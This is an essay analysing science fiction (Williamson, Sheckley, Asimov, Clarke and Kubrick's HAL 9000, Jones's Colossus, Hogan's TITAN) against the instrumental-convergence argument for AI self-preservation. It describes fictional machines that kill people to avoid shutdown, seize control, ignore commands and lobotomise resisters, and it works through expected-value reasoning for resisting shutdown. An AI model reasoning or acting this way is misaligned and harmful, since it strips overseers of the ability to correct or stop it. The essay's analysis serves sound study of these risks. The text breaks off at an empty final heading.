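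The humanoids find harm nearly everywhere. One tells Underhill that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, and another won't give him door knobs, because people no longer need to open doors. In *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Williamson with Asimov, Stoddard (2006) adds that the humanoids won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces. They won't let her read novels either, because the characters are unhappy.

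The humanoids are only the limbs and senses of one brain, Central, which controls and powers them all from the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away. If somebody destroyed Central, every humanoid on every planet would stop, leaving the people they look after unguarded. The Prime Directive doesn't mention Central or require the humanoids to preserve themselves. Stoddard noticed this and explained that they preserve themselves anyway because otherwise they couldn't serve, obey or guard anyone.

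Stoddard published this complete statement of derived self-preservation in January 2006, nearly two years before Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives*. However, Stoddard was describing one directive in one story and didn't suggest that other goals would have the same effect.

In Williamson's own explanation, at least part of Central's self-protection is built in. Its inventor, Sledge, had done research in physics that led to a war that devastated his planet. He lost his faith in people and decided to build machines that nobody could ever use for war or crime. He designed Central to protect itself from human interference because anyone who could tamper with it could stop it from keeping people safe. As with Dr Gall's robots, it was the maker who reasoned that the machine should protect itself.

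The humanoids also act before anybody attacks Central. Sledge tells Underhill his story and warns him to keep it secret, because the humanoids have efficient ways of removing "purposes that threaten their discharge of the Prime Directive". That phrase covers anything that could stop them from doing their job, not only an attack on Central, so they would have the same reason to act against a man who wanted to change their orders as against a man with a bomb.

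The humanoids' usual method is brain surgery. Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, which describes a radio version of the story, calls it lobotomy. One humanoid assures Underhill that they can't injure a human being except to prevent greater injury to another. This rule doesn't seem to forbid the surgery, perhaps because the humanoids regard it as treatment that makes the patient happier.

The same directive explains why the humanoids spread. It applies to "men", not only to the people of Wing IV, so they have work to do as long as any planet is without them. The first one Underhill meets tells him they are anxious to bring their service to his planet because they have ended human unhappiness on so many others. They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in return for permanent service. Underhill refuses to sign, and the bank, now staffed by humanoids, forces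 his business into bankruptcy.

The humanoids would have a reason to reach more people even if nothing threatened Central, because doing so is part of their job. Protecting Central, however, matters only because the job depends on it.

An amendment to the Prime Directive bars the humanoids from entering Sledge's home, or from helping or hindering him, unless he asks. This rule outweighs their reason to stop him, as the penalty for tampering did in the earlier worked example, so they leave him alone with his tools. With Underhill's help, he builds a weapon meant to destroy Central from Two Rivers.

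The attack fails, and his immunity doesn't save him. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill sees the change in him and hurriedly tells the humanoids that he himself is perfectly happy and doesn't need an operation.

Stoddard treats the Three Laws and the Prime Directive as two statements of the same basic assumptions, which lead to different conduct. This understates how much they differ on self-preservation. The Third Law makes survival a separate duty, so Asimov could rank it below obedience. Williamson's humanoids have no such duty to rank or remove. To stop them from protecting Central, Sledge would have to change the command that they guard people, or add an exception to it like the one he made for himself.

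Stoddard's later appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, presents "With Folded Hands" as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's stories. If Williamson was answering Asimov's early robot stories, "The Evitable Conflict" looks like a continuation of the same exchange. Asimov's Machines neutralise their opponents more gently than the humanoids do, and Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful. But the resemblance between the stories doesn't by itself show that Asimov took the idea from Williamson.

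### Sheckley's stretched definition

The machines in Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953) also resist being switched off because of a well-meant order, but they come to do so in a different way. Watchbirds are flying robots that detect would-be murderers from their brain waves and glands and knock them down with an electric shock. Some murderers don't give off these signals, so a simple watchbird would prevent only about 70% of murders. The designers therefore added learning circuits, and every bird shares what it learns with all the others.

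Gelsen, one of seven manufacturers, is uneasy about machines that learn. Macintyre, his chief engineer, teases him for imagining that they will wake up and decide to rule the world, and insists that watchbirds have no more consciousness or will than a thermometer. He says their circuits contain a purpose, which is to stop living organisms from committing murder, and a definition of murder as violence by one living organism that stops the functions of another. The rest is for recognising murderers, but nobody has defined a living organism.

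The watchbirds soon knock out a slaughterhouse worker and stop an execution. They prevent fishermen from fishing, and an old man dies of a shock he receives for trying to swat a fly. When the government orders a shutdown, a manufacturer called Monroe switches off about a quarter of its birds. The rest of the network receives the data and concludes that switching off a watchbird must be murder, because watchbirds do most of the things that living organisms do and nobody has told them that they aren't alive. The next engineer who tries it ends up unconscious. Gelsen protests that the birds "haven't got any sense of self-preservation", which had been true until they reached that conclusion.

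The watchbirds' reasoning is easy to confuse with Omohundro's, since both lead from the order to stop murders to the unconscious engineer. Side by side, they look like this:

- **Stretched definition:** Murder means stopping a living organism. A watchbird is a living organism, and switching it off stops it. Switching it off is therefore murder, and watchbirds must prevent murder.
- **Means-end reasoning:** A watchbird's task is to stop murders. It can't stop any while it is off. It should therefore stay on.

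Sheckley's watchbird protects itself because it counts as a potential victim, whereas in means-end reasoning it would do so because it is useful for preventing murder. Several details of the plot make sense only on Sheckley's version. The birds also protect cars and radios, and when a driver who wants to take a nap reaches for his ignition key to turn off the car, a watchbird knocks him back against the side of it. Cars do nothing to prevent murder, but the watchbirds consider them alive because they run.

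The birds also stop going back to the factory for their weekly repairs, because engineers switch them off there. Macintyre estimates that they will wear out within a year. A watchbird that wanted to keep working would look for a way to get repaired, since a broken one stops no murders. Monroe also switches off a quarter of its birds before the others object. Means-end reasoning would have given the first bird switched off a reason to resist, whether or not it counted as alive.

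The University of Sydney's online review *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* attributes the disaster to learning combined with "absolute literal-mindedness". This explanation fits the execution, which meets the definition of murder in the birds' circuits, but it fits the radios less well, because no literal reading of "living organism" includes a radio. The birds defend themselves because of their very loose idea of what counts as alive, rather than their literal reading of murder.

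Finally, the manufacturers build faster and better-armoured machines called Hawks to hunt the watchbirds down. The watchbirds learn to take cover and warn one another about this new threat to living organisms. Sheckley writes that one of the watchbirds fires back "angrily", but he also states that they have no consciousness, so the word doesn't mean that they feel a drive to defend themselves. The Hawks have learning circuits too, and in the last lines one discovers that there are other kinds of living organisms to kill.

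### One order or almost any order?

The four questions give the following results for these stories.

| Story | Does the machine protect itself? | Why? | General claim? | Resources and goal preservation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Runaround" | Yes, unless human safety or a strong enough order outweighs it | Built-in drive, stronger in expensive models | No | No |
| "With Folded Hands" | Yes | Partly built in by Sledge, partly derived from the Prime Directive | No | The humanoids take over property and remove people's wish to interfere, but only for the sake of this directive |
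| "The Evitable Conflict" | Yes, according to Calvin | Derived from the First Law | No | The Machines already control the economy and weaken anyone who might end that control |
| "Watchbird" | Yes, once the birds count themselves as alive | A stretched definition of a living organism | No | No: the birds turn down repairs and let their own definitions drift |

Calvin gives the clearest derivation, but her premises are about humanity and its economy. If one of the Machines only forecast rain, losing it would be only a nuisance, so her argument would give it little or no reason to protect itself. Omohundro's argument would still apply. Calvin has spent her whole career studying robots that obey the First Law, but she draws this conclusion only about the four Machines that the world economy depends on.

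The humanoids behave the same way on planet after planet, but they always have the same directive. Williamson doesn't ask what Central would do if Sledge had built it to mine palladium or compose music.

Sheckley is the only one of the three who gives machines in the same story opposite jobs. The watchbirds exist to prevent killing and the Hawks exist to kill, and both end up attacking things their makers never meant them to attack. Gelsen sees a pattern, and before the Hawks have finished off the watchbirds, he tells Macintyre to start designing something that can hunt the Hawks. He worries in general about machines that learn and that nobody controls. But the watchbirds and the Hawks are alike in that the categories they act on keep growing, and Sheckley gives no sign that the Hawks care about their own survival.

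The characters in these stories also draw lessons narrower than the convergence argument. Gelsen concludes that people shouldn't hand a machine a job that is their own responsibility, and Sledge thinks he went wrong by trying to build a perfect machine. Stoddard reads Asimov as welcoming a planned economy and Williamson as warning against one. On all of these readings, the danger comes from putting machines in charge of people's welfare. Somebody who accepted this would keep machines out of government and policing, but would see no reason to worry about a robot that only played chess.

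## Do HAL 9000 and Colossus protect themselves for their missions or for their own sake?

HAL 9000 runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and in the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it. Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good were among the film's scientific advisers. Colossus controls the American nuclear arsenal in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation. Unlike Asimov's Machines, which leave Susan Calvin to guess their reasons, both computers explain themselves to the people they threaten. Their explanations are mixed, though, and HAL's differ between versions of the story.

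### What HAL says in the film

HAL is the computer aboard the *Discovery*, which is carrying five astronauts to Jupiter. David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and the other three are in hibernation. HAL announces that the AE-35, a unit that keeps the ship's antenna pointing at Earth, is about to fail. The astronauts test it and find nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL made a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect him if he is malfunctioning. HAL reads their lips through the window. He then kills Poole during a spacewalk, turns off the hibernating astronauts' life support and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

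Bowman asks HAL what the problem is. A University of Illinois course page gives HAL's answer as "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." Bowman pretends not to understand, and HAL says he knows about the plan to disconnect him and can't allow that to happen.

These lines are the film's best evidence that HAL protects himself for the sake of the mission. Together they almost make the argument that disconnecting him would put the mission at risk, and that the mission is too important for him to allow this. However, HAL never says that the mission would fail without him. The audience has to infer that step, and a computer that simply didn't want to die could have used the mission as an excuse.

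Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock and starts removing HAL's memory units. According to Shmoop's *2001*, a page of quotations from the film, HAL admits to some very poor decisions, promises that his work will return to normal, and says he still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission. Then he begs Bowman to stop and says that he is afraid and can feel his mind going. He seems to mean it this time, whereas the "I'm afraid" he used when refusing to open the doors was only a polite formula.

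USC's *2001* describes the scene as a computer pleading for his life, and notes that Bowman works in near silence, just as HAL was silent while he killed the sleepers. The scene is hard to watch any other way, but a machine without feelings would also plead if it needed to stay on and had no other way to influence Bowman. HAL tries reassurance and promises before he mentions fear, which is roughly what a negotiator would do. On the other hand, he keeps describing his fading mind when doing so plainly doesn't help him.

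Kubrick included a scene that leaves the question open, perhaps deliberately. Early in the film, a television interviewer asks whether HAL has emotions. Bowman replies that HAL acts as if he does, because his programmers wanted him to be easier to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the emotions are real.

Self-protection also can't explain how the trouble starts, because HAL reports the fault before anyone has thought of disconnecting him. He has just been asking Bowman about the rumours and secrecy surrounding the mission. After disconnecting HAL, Bowman learns from a recorded briefing that the ship is investigating a signal sent towards Jupiter by an object on the Moon, and that HAL was the only one awake on board who knew. The audience can guess that the secret had something to do with HAL's breakdown, but nobody in the film makes the connection.

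Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a page about the director's papers, reproduces part of an abandoned draft of the script in which a second computer speaks to Bowman as he disconnects HAL. It introduces itself as HAL's friend, tells Bowman he is doing the right thing and calls HAL "dangerously unreliable". According to Archives Hub, the second computer was included to explain HAL's behaviour. In that version, one HAL computer thinks another should be switched off when it stops working properly, so resistance to shutdown looks like a defect in one machine.

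### Guilt and death in Clarke's novel

In Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Mission Control warns the *Discovery*'s crew after HAL's first false alarm that it may have to disconnect him temporarily to analyse his program. After the second, the Chief Programmer, Dr Simonson, blames a "programming conflict" and orders the disconnection. He is about to list the steps when the ship's antenna swings away from Earth and his voice fades out. Poole goes outside to repair the antenna, and a pod under HAL's control hits and kills him.

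Bowman decides to wake the sleepers and asks for manual control of the hibernation units. HAL offers to handle it himself, suggests that Bowman take a stress pill, and then cites a subroutine that puts the computer in charge when the crew are dead or incapacitated. When Bowman threatens to disconnect him, HAL says this would be a terrible mistake. Bowman repeats the threat, and HAL hands over the controls. Soon afterwards, HAL opens the airlock doors, killing the three sleepers and nearly killing Bowman.

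Clarke explains all this in a chapter of about a page, called "Need to Know":

1. Since HAL first became conscious, his only reason for existing has been to carry out his assigned program.
2. The mission's planners ordered him to hide its purpose from Bowman and Poole. Concealing the truth gives him a sense of wrongness, which Clarke compares to human guilt.
3. He begins to make mistakes that he can't admit to. He also tries to break the link with Earth, where people monitor his performance, though he wouldn't admit this even to himself.
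4. He then learns that he may be disconnected. To HAL this means death, because he has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again.
5. He will therefore protect himself with every weapon he has.
6. After that, he will follow his orders for the ultimate emergency and continue the mission alone.

Step 1 is very close to the starting point of Omohundro's argument. A machine with a single aim can't achieve it while it is off. Clarke could have said this in one more sentence, but he instead has guilt and dread lead HAL from his aim to self-defence. He mentions the mission again only at the end of the chapter, after the words "And then", as something HAL will do once he is safe.

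HAL's dread also rests on a factual mistake, because he doesn't understand that a shutdown, like sleep, can be temporary. Clarke writes that HAL might have coped with the conflict over secrecy, as people cope with their neuroses, if the threat of disconnection had not challenged his existence. If he had understood sleep, he might have accepted a temporary shutdown. For Omohundro's chess robot, an hour switched off is bad only if it means fewer games of chess, so the robot needs no theory of death.

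Clarke may have hinted at a built-in drive as well. One of the panels Bowman dismantles is labeled "EGO-REINFORCEMENT", which suggests that HAL's makers deliberately gave him a sense of self, though Clarke doesn't explain what the units do. As Bowman pulls them out, HAL protests that years of experience and an irreplaceable amount of effort have gone into him. He then mentions his enthusiasm for the mission, and later protests that he will become nothing.

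### Could the mission have managed without HAL?

Mission Control tells Poole that its own computers can take over. It says that the time lag will cause problems, but that its studies show control from Earth is perfectly satisfactory at this stage. HAL hears this too, so his situation is close to the case in which someone else will finish the job.

If a replacement would complete the task with probability *s*, a shutdown loses only (1 − *s*)*V* in the earlier formula, instead of the whole value *V*. With a probability *p* of shutdown, HAL has a reason to resist only if *p*(1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *c*, the loss from resisting. Suppose the disconnection is certain and Earth has a 90% chance of completing the mission. Resisting is then worth at most 0.1*V*, so HAL has a reason to commit the murders only if they reduce the mission's value by less than a tenth.

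Killing the sleeping crew members would probably harm the mission much more than disconnecting HAL would. Clarke calls the three sleepers the ship's "real payload" because they have trained for the secret part of the mission. HAL kills the only specialists on board to prevent a switch to Earth control that Mission Control considers safe. A computer that cared only about the mission should at least have hesitated.

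HAL may see the odds differently. He tells Bowman that he is far more capable of supervising the ship, and that his memory can handle everything the mission requires. Signals already take at least two hours to reach Earth and return, so Mission Control would react late to any problem. If HAL thinks Earth has only a 50% chance of success and human specialists add little, he could decide that resistance is justified.

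This is probably the strongest case for reading the novel's HAL as an instrumental reasoner, because overconfidence could explain his actions without any fear. It also explains his false surrender over the hibernation controls, since giving way for a few minutes did him no harm and stopped Bowman from going straight to the memory vault. However, when Clarke describes HAL's thoughts, he mentions fear of death but no estimate of the mission's chances.

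### The diagnosis in *2010*

In Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) and Peter Hyams's film *2010* (1984), another crew travels to the abandoned *Discovery*. Dr Chandra, who taught HAL, goes with them to switch him back on and find out what went wrong. In the film, Chandra explains that officials told HAL the mission's secret purpose and ordered him to hide it from Bowman and Poole. They also programmed him to finish the mission alone if the crew died or could no longer act.

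Chandra says that the secrecy conflicted with HAL's basic purpose of processing information without distorting or concealing it. HAL got caught in what Chandra calls an "H. Moebius loop", a fault that can occur in advanced computers with autonomous goal-seeking programs. People who found it easy to lie had told him to lie, and since he didn't know how, he became paranoid. In the novel, Chandra guesses that HAL came to see killing his colleagues as the only way out.

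This diagnosis suggests that HAL could have concluded that the crew had to die even if nobody had ever threatened to disconnect him. He has to complete the mission, keep its purpose from two men, and never conceal information. He can't do all of this while the men are alive. Once they are dead, there is nobody to keep the secret from, and his emergency orders are to carry on. Chandra doesn't set out the reasoning this neatly, and he still attributes part of what happened to paranoia.

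The end of *2010* is a much better test of HAL's motives, because the mission comes to require his destruction. The crew must leave Jupiter quickly, and only *Discovery*'s engines can launch their own ship, the *Leonov*, in time. HAL has to control the burn and stay behind. At first the crew hide the danger from him because they expect him to refuse, but when Chandra tells him the truth, he agrees to go ahead. In the film, Chandra offers to stay with him, and HAL replies that it would be better for the mission if Chandra left.

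HAL lets the countdown continue, as a machine that valued its survival only for the mission's sake would, although a survival instinct would have given him a strong reason to stop it. The 1984 film is therefore better evidence for an instrumental HAL than either version of *2001*. It isn't conclusive, since Chandra has repaired HAL and erased his memories of the breakdown, and the repaired HAL may not share the motives of the one that killed Poole. HAL also asks whether he will dream, which suggests that he still takes some interest in what happens to him.

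### Which of HAL's motives would survive a change?

HAL has at least four possible reasons for acting as he does. The table applies the counterfactual check to each of them.

| Possible motive | If HAL had no feelings | If HAL had another mission |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between truth and secrecy | His orders would still conflict and might cause errors, but he wouldn't feel guilty | It would disappear, unless the new mission also had a secret |
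| Belief that disconnection is death | He might keep the belief but would no longer dread it | It would remain |
| Orders to continue alone | They would remain | They would disappear, unless the new mission came with the same orders |
| The mission will fail without him | It would remain | It would remain if the new mission also depended on him |

Only the last motive could remain after both changes, and it is the one Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about. In *2001*, the evidence for it is mainly HAL's remark about the importance of the mission and, in the novel, his boasts about his abilities. Clarke gives far more attention to HAL's guilt and dread, which require him to have feelings or something very like them.

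In the novel, HAL feels a drive to survive, and contradictory orders bring on the crisis. Kubrick's film doesn't settle whether HAL acts from fear or for the mission. In *2010*, HAL protected himself in the past but doesn't in the present, and Chandra mostly blames the orders HAL was given.

None of these versions claims that almost any goal would lead a machine to defend itself. Clarke could have made that claim using the two computers of HAL's model at Mission Control, which agree that he is at fault. If the claim were true, these computers should be dangerous as well, and Bowman might wonder whether it was wise to give them control of the ship. Neither he nor Mission Control worries about this. Dr Simonson's talk of a programming conflict implies that a 9000 computer with consistent orders is safe.

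HAL doesn't try to gather resources either, beyond taking control of the ship. He also never argues for preserving his goals, though the story could easily have included this. Mission Control wants to analyse his program, and presumably to correct it, so he could have objected that a corrected HAL might no longer care about the mission in the same way. Instead, he objects that he is valuable and that he will cease to exist.

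HAL's remark outside the pod bay is also limited as evidence because it depends on the nature of the mission. Clarke describes the mission as the most important in human history, and its planners kept it secret from most of the people involved. HAL tells Bowman that it is too important to put at risk. He could hardly say that about a routine cargo delivery, but Omohundro's reasoning would apply there too.

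### The fortress around Colossus

Jones set his novel in the second half of the twenty-second century, according to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*. Joseph Sargent's 1970 film moves the story to the Cold War of its own time but otherwise stays close to the book. In both, Professor Charles Forbin builds a computer that takes over the defence of the United States and its allies, including their nuclear missiles. Kirkus Reviews wrote of the novel that nobody can touch Colossus once it has started, "let alone turn it off".

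In the film, Forbin builds Colossus inside a mountain, with its own power supply and a belt of radiation to keep people out, and leaves himself no way in. He explains that if anyone attacks the power supply, emergency circuits will take appropriate action. HAL's makers also gave him six separate power systems with an armoured nuclear backup, but in Clarke's novel they left the door of his memory vault unlocked.

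Colossus protects itself from the first day because its designers built the protection in. This was sensible, since an enemy who could break into the machine could disarm the whole country, and that vulnerability would make it a weak deterrent. Sledge had similar reasons for making Central safe from interference in "With Folded Hands". In both stories, the designers assume that only other people will try to interfere.

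The President also rules out emotional motives in advance, telling the public in the film that Colossus knows no fear, hatred or envy and can't act in a fit of temper. The University of Sydney's *Colossus (1970)* (2022) similarly describes a computer that isn't emotional, psychotic or stupid, and whose code contains one imperative, to prevent war.

### What Colossus does with its orders

Almost as soon as Forbin switches it on, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, which the Americans knew nothing about. Colossus asks for a link, and the two machines exchange mathematics that the human scientists soon can't follow. The alarmed governments cut the connection, and Colossus and Guardian respond by launching missiles. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* reports that the American strike hits its target, but the leaders then hurriedly restore the link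 and the machines counter the Soviet strike.

From then on, Colossus gives the orders. It puts Forbin under constant surveillance. When two programmers try to disable it by overloading it, it has them shot. American and Soviet officials start replacing parts of the missiles with dummies during routine maintenance, so the warheads won't go off. Colossus lets them carry on for a while, then detonates warheads at missile sites in both countries. TCM's *The Forbin Project* describes the explosions as retaliation for sabotage.

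Colossus then addresses the world as the voice of World Control and offers it a choice between obedience and death. In the part of the speech that RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes, it says that its makers' aim was to prevent war, that it has achieved this aim, and that it will not permit war. It also says that it had to kill thousands of people to establish control and prevent the deaths of millions later.

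The comparison of thousands with millions is explicit means-end reasoning, which HAL never offers. With invented figures, suppose that Colossus kills 10,000 people to stay in control, and that a nuclear war would kill 100 million. Its actions then save more lives on average than they take, as long as giving up control would raise the chance of war by more than one in ten thousand. A machine that counted only lives and gave no weight to freedom would easily decide to keep control.

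Strange Horizons concludes more broadly that Colossus has to control humanity to secure peace, because human beings are the main source of war. That explanation fits Colossus's conduct better than a survival instinct does. Losing the link with Guardian doesn't threaten to switch Colossus off, since it is still safe inside its mountain, yet it fires a missile to get the link back. The link serves its orders, because two superpowers can't go to war with each other if a single system controls both their missiles.

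The sabotage of the missiles is similar. Colossus would keep running without working warheads, but it could no longer enforce peace. (A machine that only wanted to survive might also fight for its weapons, in case someone tried to dig it out later.) In both episodes, Colossus is defending its ability to do its job, and its survival matters only because the job requires it.

This is also the best way to understand Colossus's refusal to let people alter its program. Nobody in the film gets as far as giving it a new purpose, and the attempt to overload it would only have disabled it. But Colossus treats interference with its workings like interference with its missiles, as an obstruction it must punish to deter others. It doesn't say that a Colossus with different orders would stop preventing war, though it could easily have worked that out.

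### Does Colossus have ambitions of its own?

The main evidence that Colossus does more than follow its orders is its last speech. In it, Colossus tells humanity that it will also solve famine, overpopulation and disease. According to RetroZap, Colossus wants Forbin to build even bigger and stronger computers. In the film, Colossus says that these will explore wider fields of truth and knowledge. None of this was in its instructions. Colossus doesn't argue that hungry people start wars or that preventing the next war takes more computing power, though someone else might.

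Colossus's language is also hard to reconcile with the University of Sydney's picture of a machine obeying one imperative. It calls war "wasteful and pointless", as if it had its own reasons for disliking it. It says that freedom is an illusion and that people will lose only the emotion of pride under its rule. It also predicts that Forbin will come to regard it with respect and even love. Forbin answers "Never!", but the prediction suggests that Colossus wants more than obedience.

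SF Encyclopedia supports the view that Colossus acts for its own sake, describing it as developing "ambitions of its own". It also calls Colossus both emotionless and arrogant, in contrast with the neurotic HAL. A machine can be both, since it can have a very high opinion of its own judgement without feeling anything. Some of the arrogance also has a practical use. People who believe that resistance is hopeless and that the machine will improve their lives are less likely to try sabotage, so a speech full of threats and promises helps a computer that wants to stay in control.

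Colossus's promises about disease and knowledge are harder to explain by its original orders. They suggest that it has acquired new final goals, or has begun to interpret "prevent war" as something like "look after humanity". If so, the orders explain why Colossus seized power but not everything it plans to do with that power. Kirkus Reviews likewise describes the machines in the novel as capable of free thought.

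Jones's two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), strengthen the reading that Colossus preserves itself to protect humanity. Colossus has been preparing for a threat from Mars, so removing it would expose humanity to that threat as well as to another war. In the last book, the Martians want oxygen from Earth. According to EBSCO's summary, Colossus decides to let them collect it because the Sun will one day swallow Earth but not Mars, and people will need Mars as a refuge. Forbin dies destroying the collection equipment, and Colossus and the Martians settle on a slower, less harmful method. Colossus will remain humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

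That last condition means Colossus's rule could end, which a machine that wanted power for its own sake would have no reason to accept. But Jones added the Martians eight years or more after the first novel, so they aren't evidence of what he had in mind in 1966. They also take Colossus further from its original task of preventing war.

Colossus does better than HAL on the second question of the test. Its designers gave it a built-in defence, which it then extends for reasons that follow largely from its orders. If Colossus had no feelings, as the President claims, nearly everything it does before the final speech would still make sense. On the fourth question, it gains a second computer, two nuclear arsenals and control of governments, and it plans to build more machines. It defends its program along with everything else, but it never explains why it should object to a change of goal.

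The story makes no general claim, however, and Colossus's mission makes it especially hard to infer one. Colossus was built to protect by identifying threats, deterring them and striking back, so when it treats Forbin's colleagues as a threat, it is applying those skills to a new set of people. Guardian behaves the same way, but it has the same job. A computer built to schedule trains would have had no missiles or armoured mountain, and nothing in the novel or the film suggests that it would have tried to get them.

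## Where does the survival drive come from in The Two Faces of Tomorrow?

TITAN, the computer network in James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), manages much of the everyday business of the Earth and the Moon, and people ask it for whatever they need. Unlike Colossus, it has no missiles, and it has no secret mission. Hogan was a British engineer who worked for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, until the year the book came out. His characters discuss machine survival far more openly than those of Clarke or Jones, asking whether a computer could develop a survival drive and what it could do with one. If any novel before Omohundro's paper contains the convergence argument, this one is a good candidate.

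### An accident on the Moon

TITAN has recently received an upgrade called HESPER (Heuristic Self-Programming Extendable Routine). HESPER lets the network learn by itself and search for the best solution to a problem, within certain limits, according to *未来の二つの顔* (Tani, 2015), an appreciation of the novel written for a Japanese computing magazine.

The trouble starts when a survey crew on the Moon needs a ridge cleared for an engineering project. In Tani's account, TITAN is told to remove it. A plot summary on Daily Kos says that the crew only sends survey data and asks what resources are available, which would mean that TITAN also mistook a question for an order. Either way, the crew would have expected earth-moving machines. TITAN instead destroys the ridge by bombarding it with the mass driver, a launcher that normally throws lunar ore into space, and the crew narrowly escapes death.

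Raymond Dyer, the computer scientist who helped to develop HESPER, explains that any problem is easy to solve if there are no constraints on the solution. One sure way to get rid of a cat's fleas, he says, is to throw the cat into an incinerator. TITAN did what the crew wanted done, but nobody had told it what they wanted to keep.

Suppose, for illustration, that diggers would need ten days to clear the ridge, the mass driver would need an hour, and TITAN ranks plans only by speed. It will then choose the mass driver however many people are standing nearby, because the calculation doesn't include their safety. A person requesting the work would never think to mention safety. Dyer is already working on this problem with a program called FISE, which is supposed to learn common sense by practising in a simulated world.

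The accident resulted from a badly specified goal, not from self-preservation. Nobody was threatening to switch TITAN off, and bombarding the ridge didn't make TITAN any safer. Nothing in the novel suggests that it would have resisted if somebody had noticed the danger and cancelled the job.

Still, the accident contains about half of Omohundro's argument. His chess robot is dangerous for the same reason as HESPER: its goal leaves out most of what people care about, so nothing in it rules out methods that would horrify them. The other half is that being switched off would obstruct a system's task, much as the ridge obstructed the building project. Anyone who saw TITAN remove the ridge in the quickest way it could might have wondered what it would do to a technician about to cut its power in the middle of a job. Hogan's characters later worry about cutting the power, but the ridge accident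 isn't what leads them to that worry.

### Hoestler's objection

After the accident, officials in Washington have to decide whether to remove HESPER, replace it with something better or give up on this kind of research. According to Tani, many people don't believe they can go back to living without HESPER. Dyer wants to replace it with FISE. But a system that learns more may also learn things nobody intended, and the officials fear that it could develop something like a survival instinct and turn on humanity. They can't safely test it on Earth.

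Dyer takes his solution from biology. He remembers a space station where scientists did research too dangerous to do on Earth, and he suggests treating computers the same way. In a chapter that Baen Books has posted online, he takes the idea to Hoestler, the first person he has to convince. Some of the colonies under construction in space are miles across and have towns, farms and lakes. Dyer wants a FISE-based system to manage the economy, ecology, transport and energy of one of them. The system would be more advanced than TITAN, so that people could see what TITAN might become in a hundred years.

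Hoestler likes the plan but sees a problem. Nothing guarantees that the system will evolve a survival drive, so they might wait years. Even if it never did, that wouldn't prove that TITAN couldn't. The officials' worst case already assumes that TITAN could evolve one, so they need to find out what TITAN could do if it did.

These are sensible objections, but they treat a survival drive as something a computer may or may not happen to develop. Omohundro's argument implies that a capable system with an economy to run would resist by default, without years of evolution, which Hoestler doesn't consider.

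Dyer doesn't either. His answer is "We build the instinct in to start with!" He adds that they don't have to wait for the system to see humans as a threat, because they can attack it. Hoestler is briefly shocked, then convinced, and by lunchtime the idea has reached Washington.

Dyer proposes writing a survival instinct into the system's code and giving the system an enemy, so that the instinct has something to work on. He says that this will make all the worst-case "maybes" come true at once, and then people can find out who outwits whom. He doesn't say how likely such an instinct is to arise without help, and his plan doesn't require him to. He assumes a machine that wants to survive and asks what would happen, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom argued for that assumption.

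The two men discuss a survival drive that people fear could evolve in TITAN and one that they will build into the machine on the station. Neither man derives the wish to survive from the work the machine has to do, although Dyer has just listed that work in some detail.

### Kim's machine with an itch

Kim, a member of Dyer's research team, writes the instinct with her group. The project takes over a nearly finished station and renames it Janus, after the Roman god with two faces. The station's future crew trains at Fort Vokes, a base on Earth. In Chapter 17 of the Baen Books text, Kim shows Dyer her latest results.

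Kim's group gives a computer two sets of tasks, one with a higher priority than the other. An ordinary computer would do the low-priority tasks only when it had no high-priority ones waiting. Kim's computer has programs that can extend themselves, and they contain an instinct to get the low-priority tasks done. The instinct becomes stronger each time one of these tasks comes up and is not run.

This works like a ratchet. Suppose the official ranking gives the important tasks a lead of 1,000 points, and each refusal adds one point to the urge to do the others. The computer will follow its orders 1,000 times, and from then on it will follow its urges instead. (These figures are invented too, and Hogan doesn't give a formula.) In Kim's test, the order of priorities has completely reversed after twenty hours, and the computer hasn't touched its main task for more than an hour. Dyer types a command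 to stop what it is doing and start the main task, and it ignores the command.

Kim says that all the machine wants to do is scratch, and that they can only stop it by switching it off. Dyer remarks that they are still in charge as long as they can keep doing that. A few minutes later, Kim switches the machine off at the console and says, "See, it's easy."

This scene is probably the closest these chapters come to the convergence argument, because it contains nearly all of its premises. The computer pursues a goal so stubbornly that it disobeys direct commands, and it can't pursue that goal while it is off. It would therefore have a reason to stop Kim from reaching the switch, even without a survival instinct, since its only instinct is for a list of minor tasks. A computer with a different list would have the same reason.

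But the computer does nothing to stop her, and neither Kim nor Dyer points out that it had a reason to. Its inaction is consistent with Omohundro's argument, since Kim's test system may not know about the switch or have any way to protect it. But Kim and Dyer come away treating disobedience and resistance to shutdown as different problems, and they rely on the switch to protect them from a machine that no longer takes orders. They never consider that a machine with a strong enough itch might try to keep them from using the switch so that it could go on scratching.

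Kim is uneasy all the same. She asks Dyer why anyone would go out of their way to create an enemy and then make bombs for it to throw at them. She has also been listening to Fred Hayes, another scientist on the project, who thinks that the dominant intelligence in a few centuries won't be human or even organic. Hayes sees machines as the next stage in a process that began with the first atomic nuclei and went on through stars, cells and brains. Each stage needs the one before it, so humans are needed to build the machines.

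This is very like Butler's letter of 1863, including the point that machines still depend on people to reproduce them. Kim's conclusion, that people build the machines but don't have to, is even a milder version of Butler's. But Hayes's theory is about why machines might replace humanity, not why any particular machine would defend itself. His dominant machines could take over from humans peacefully, without any of them resisting a technician.

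### Can people always pull the plug?

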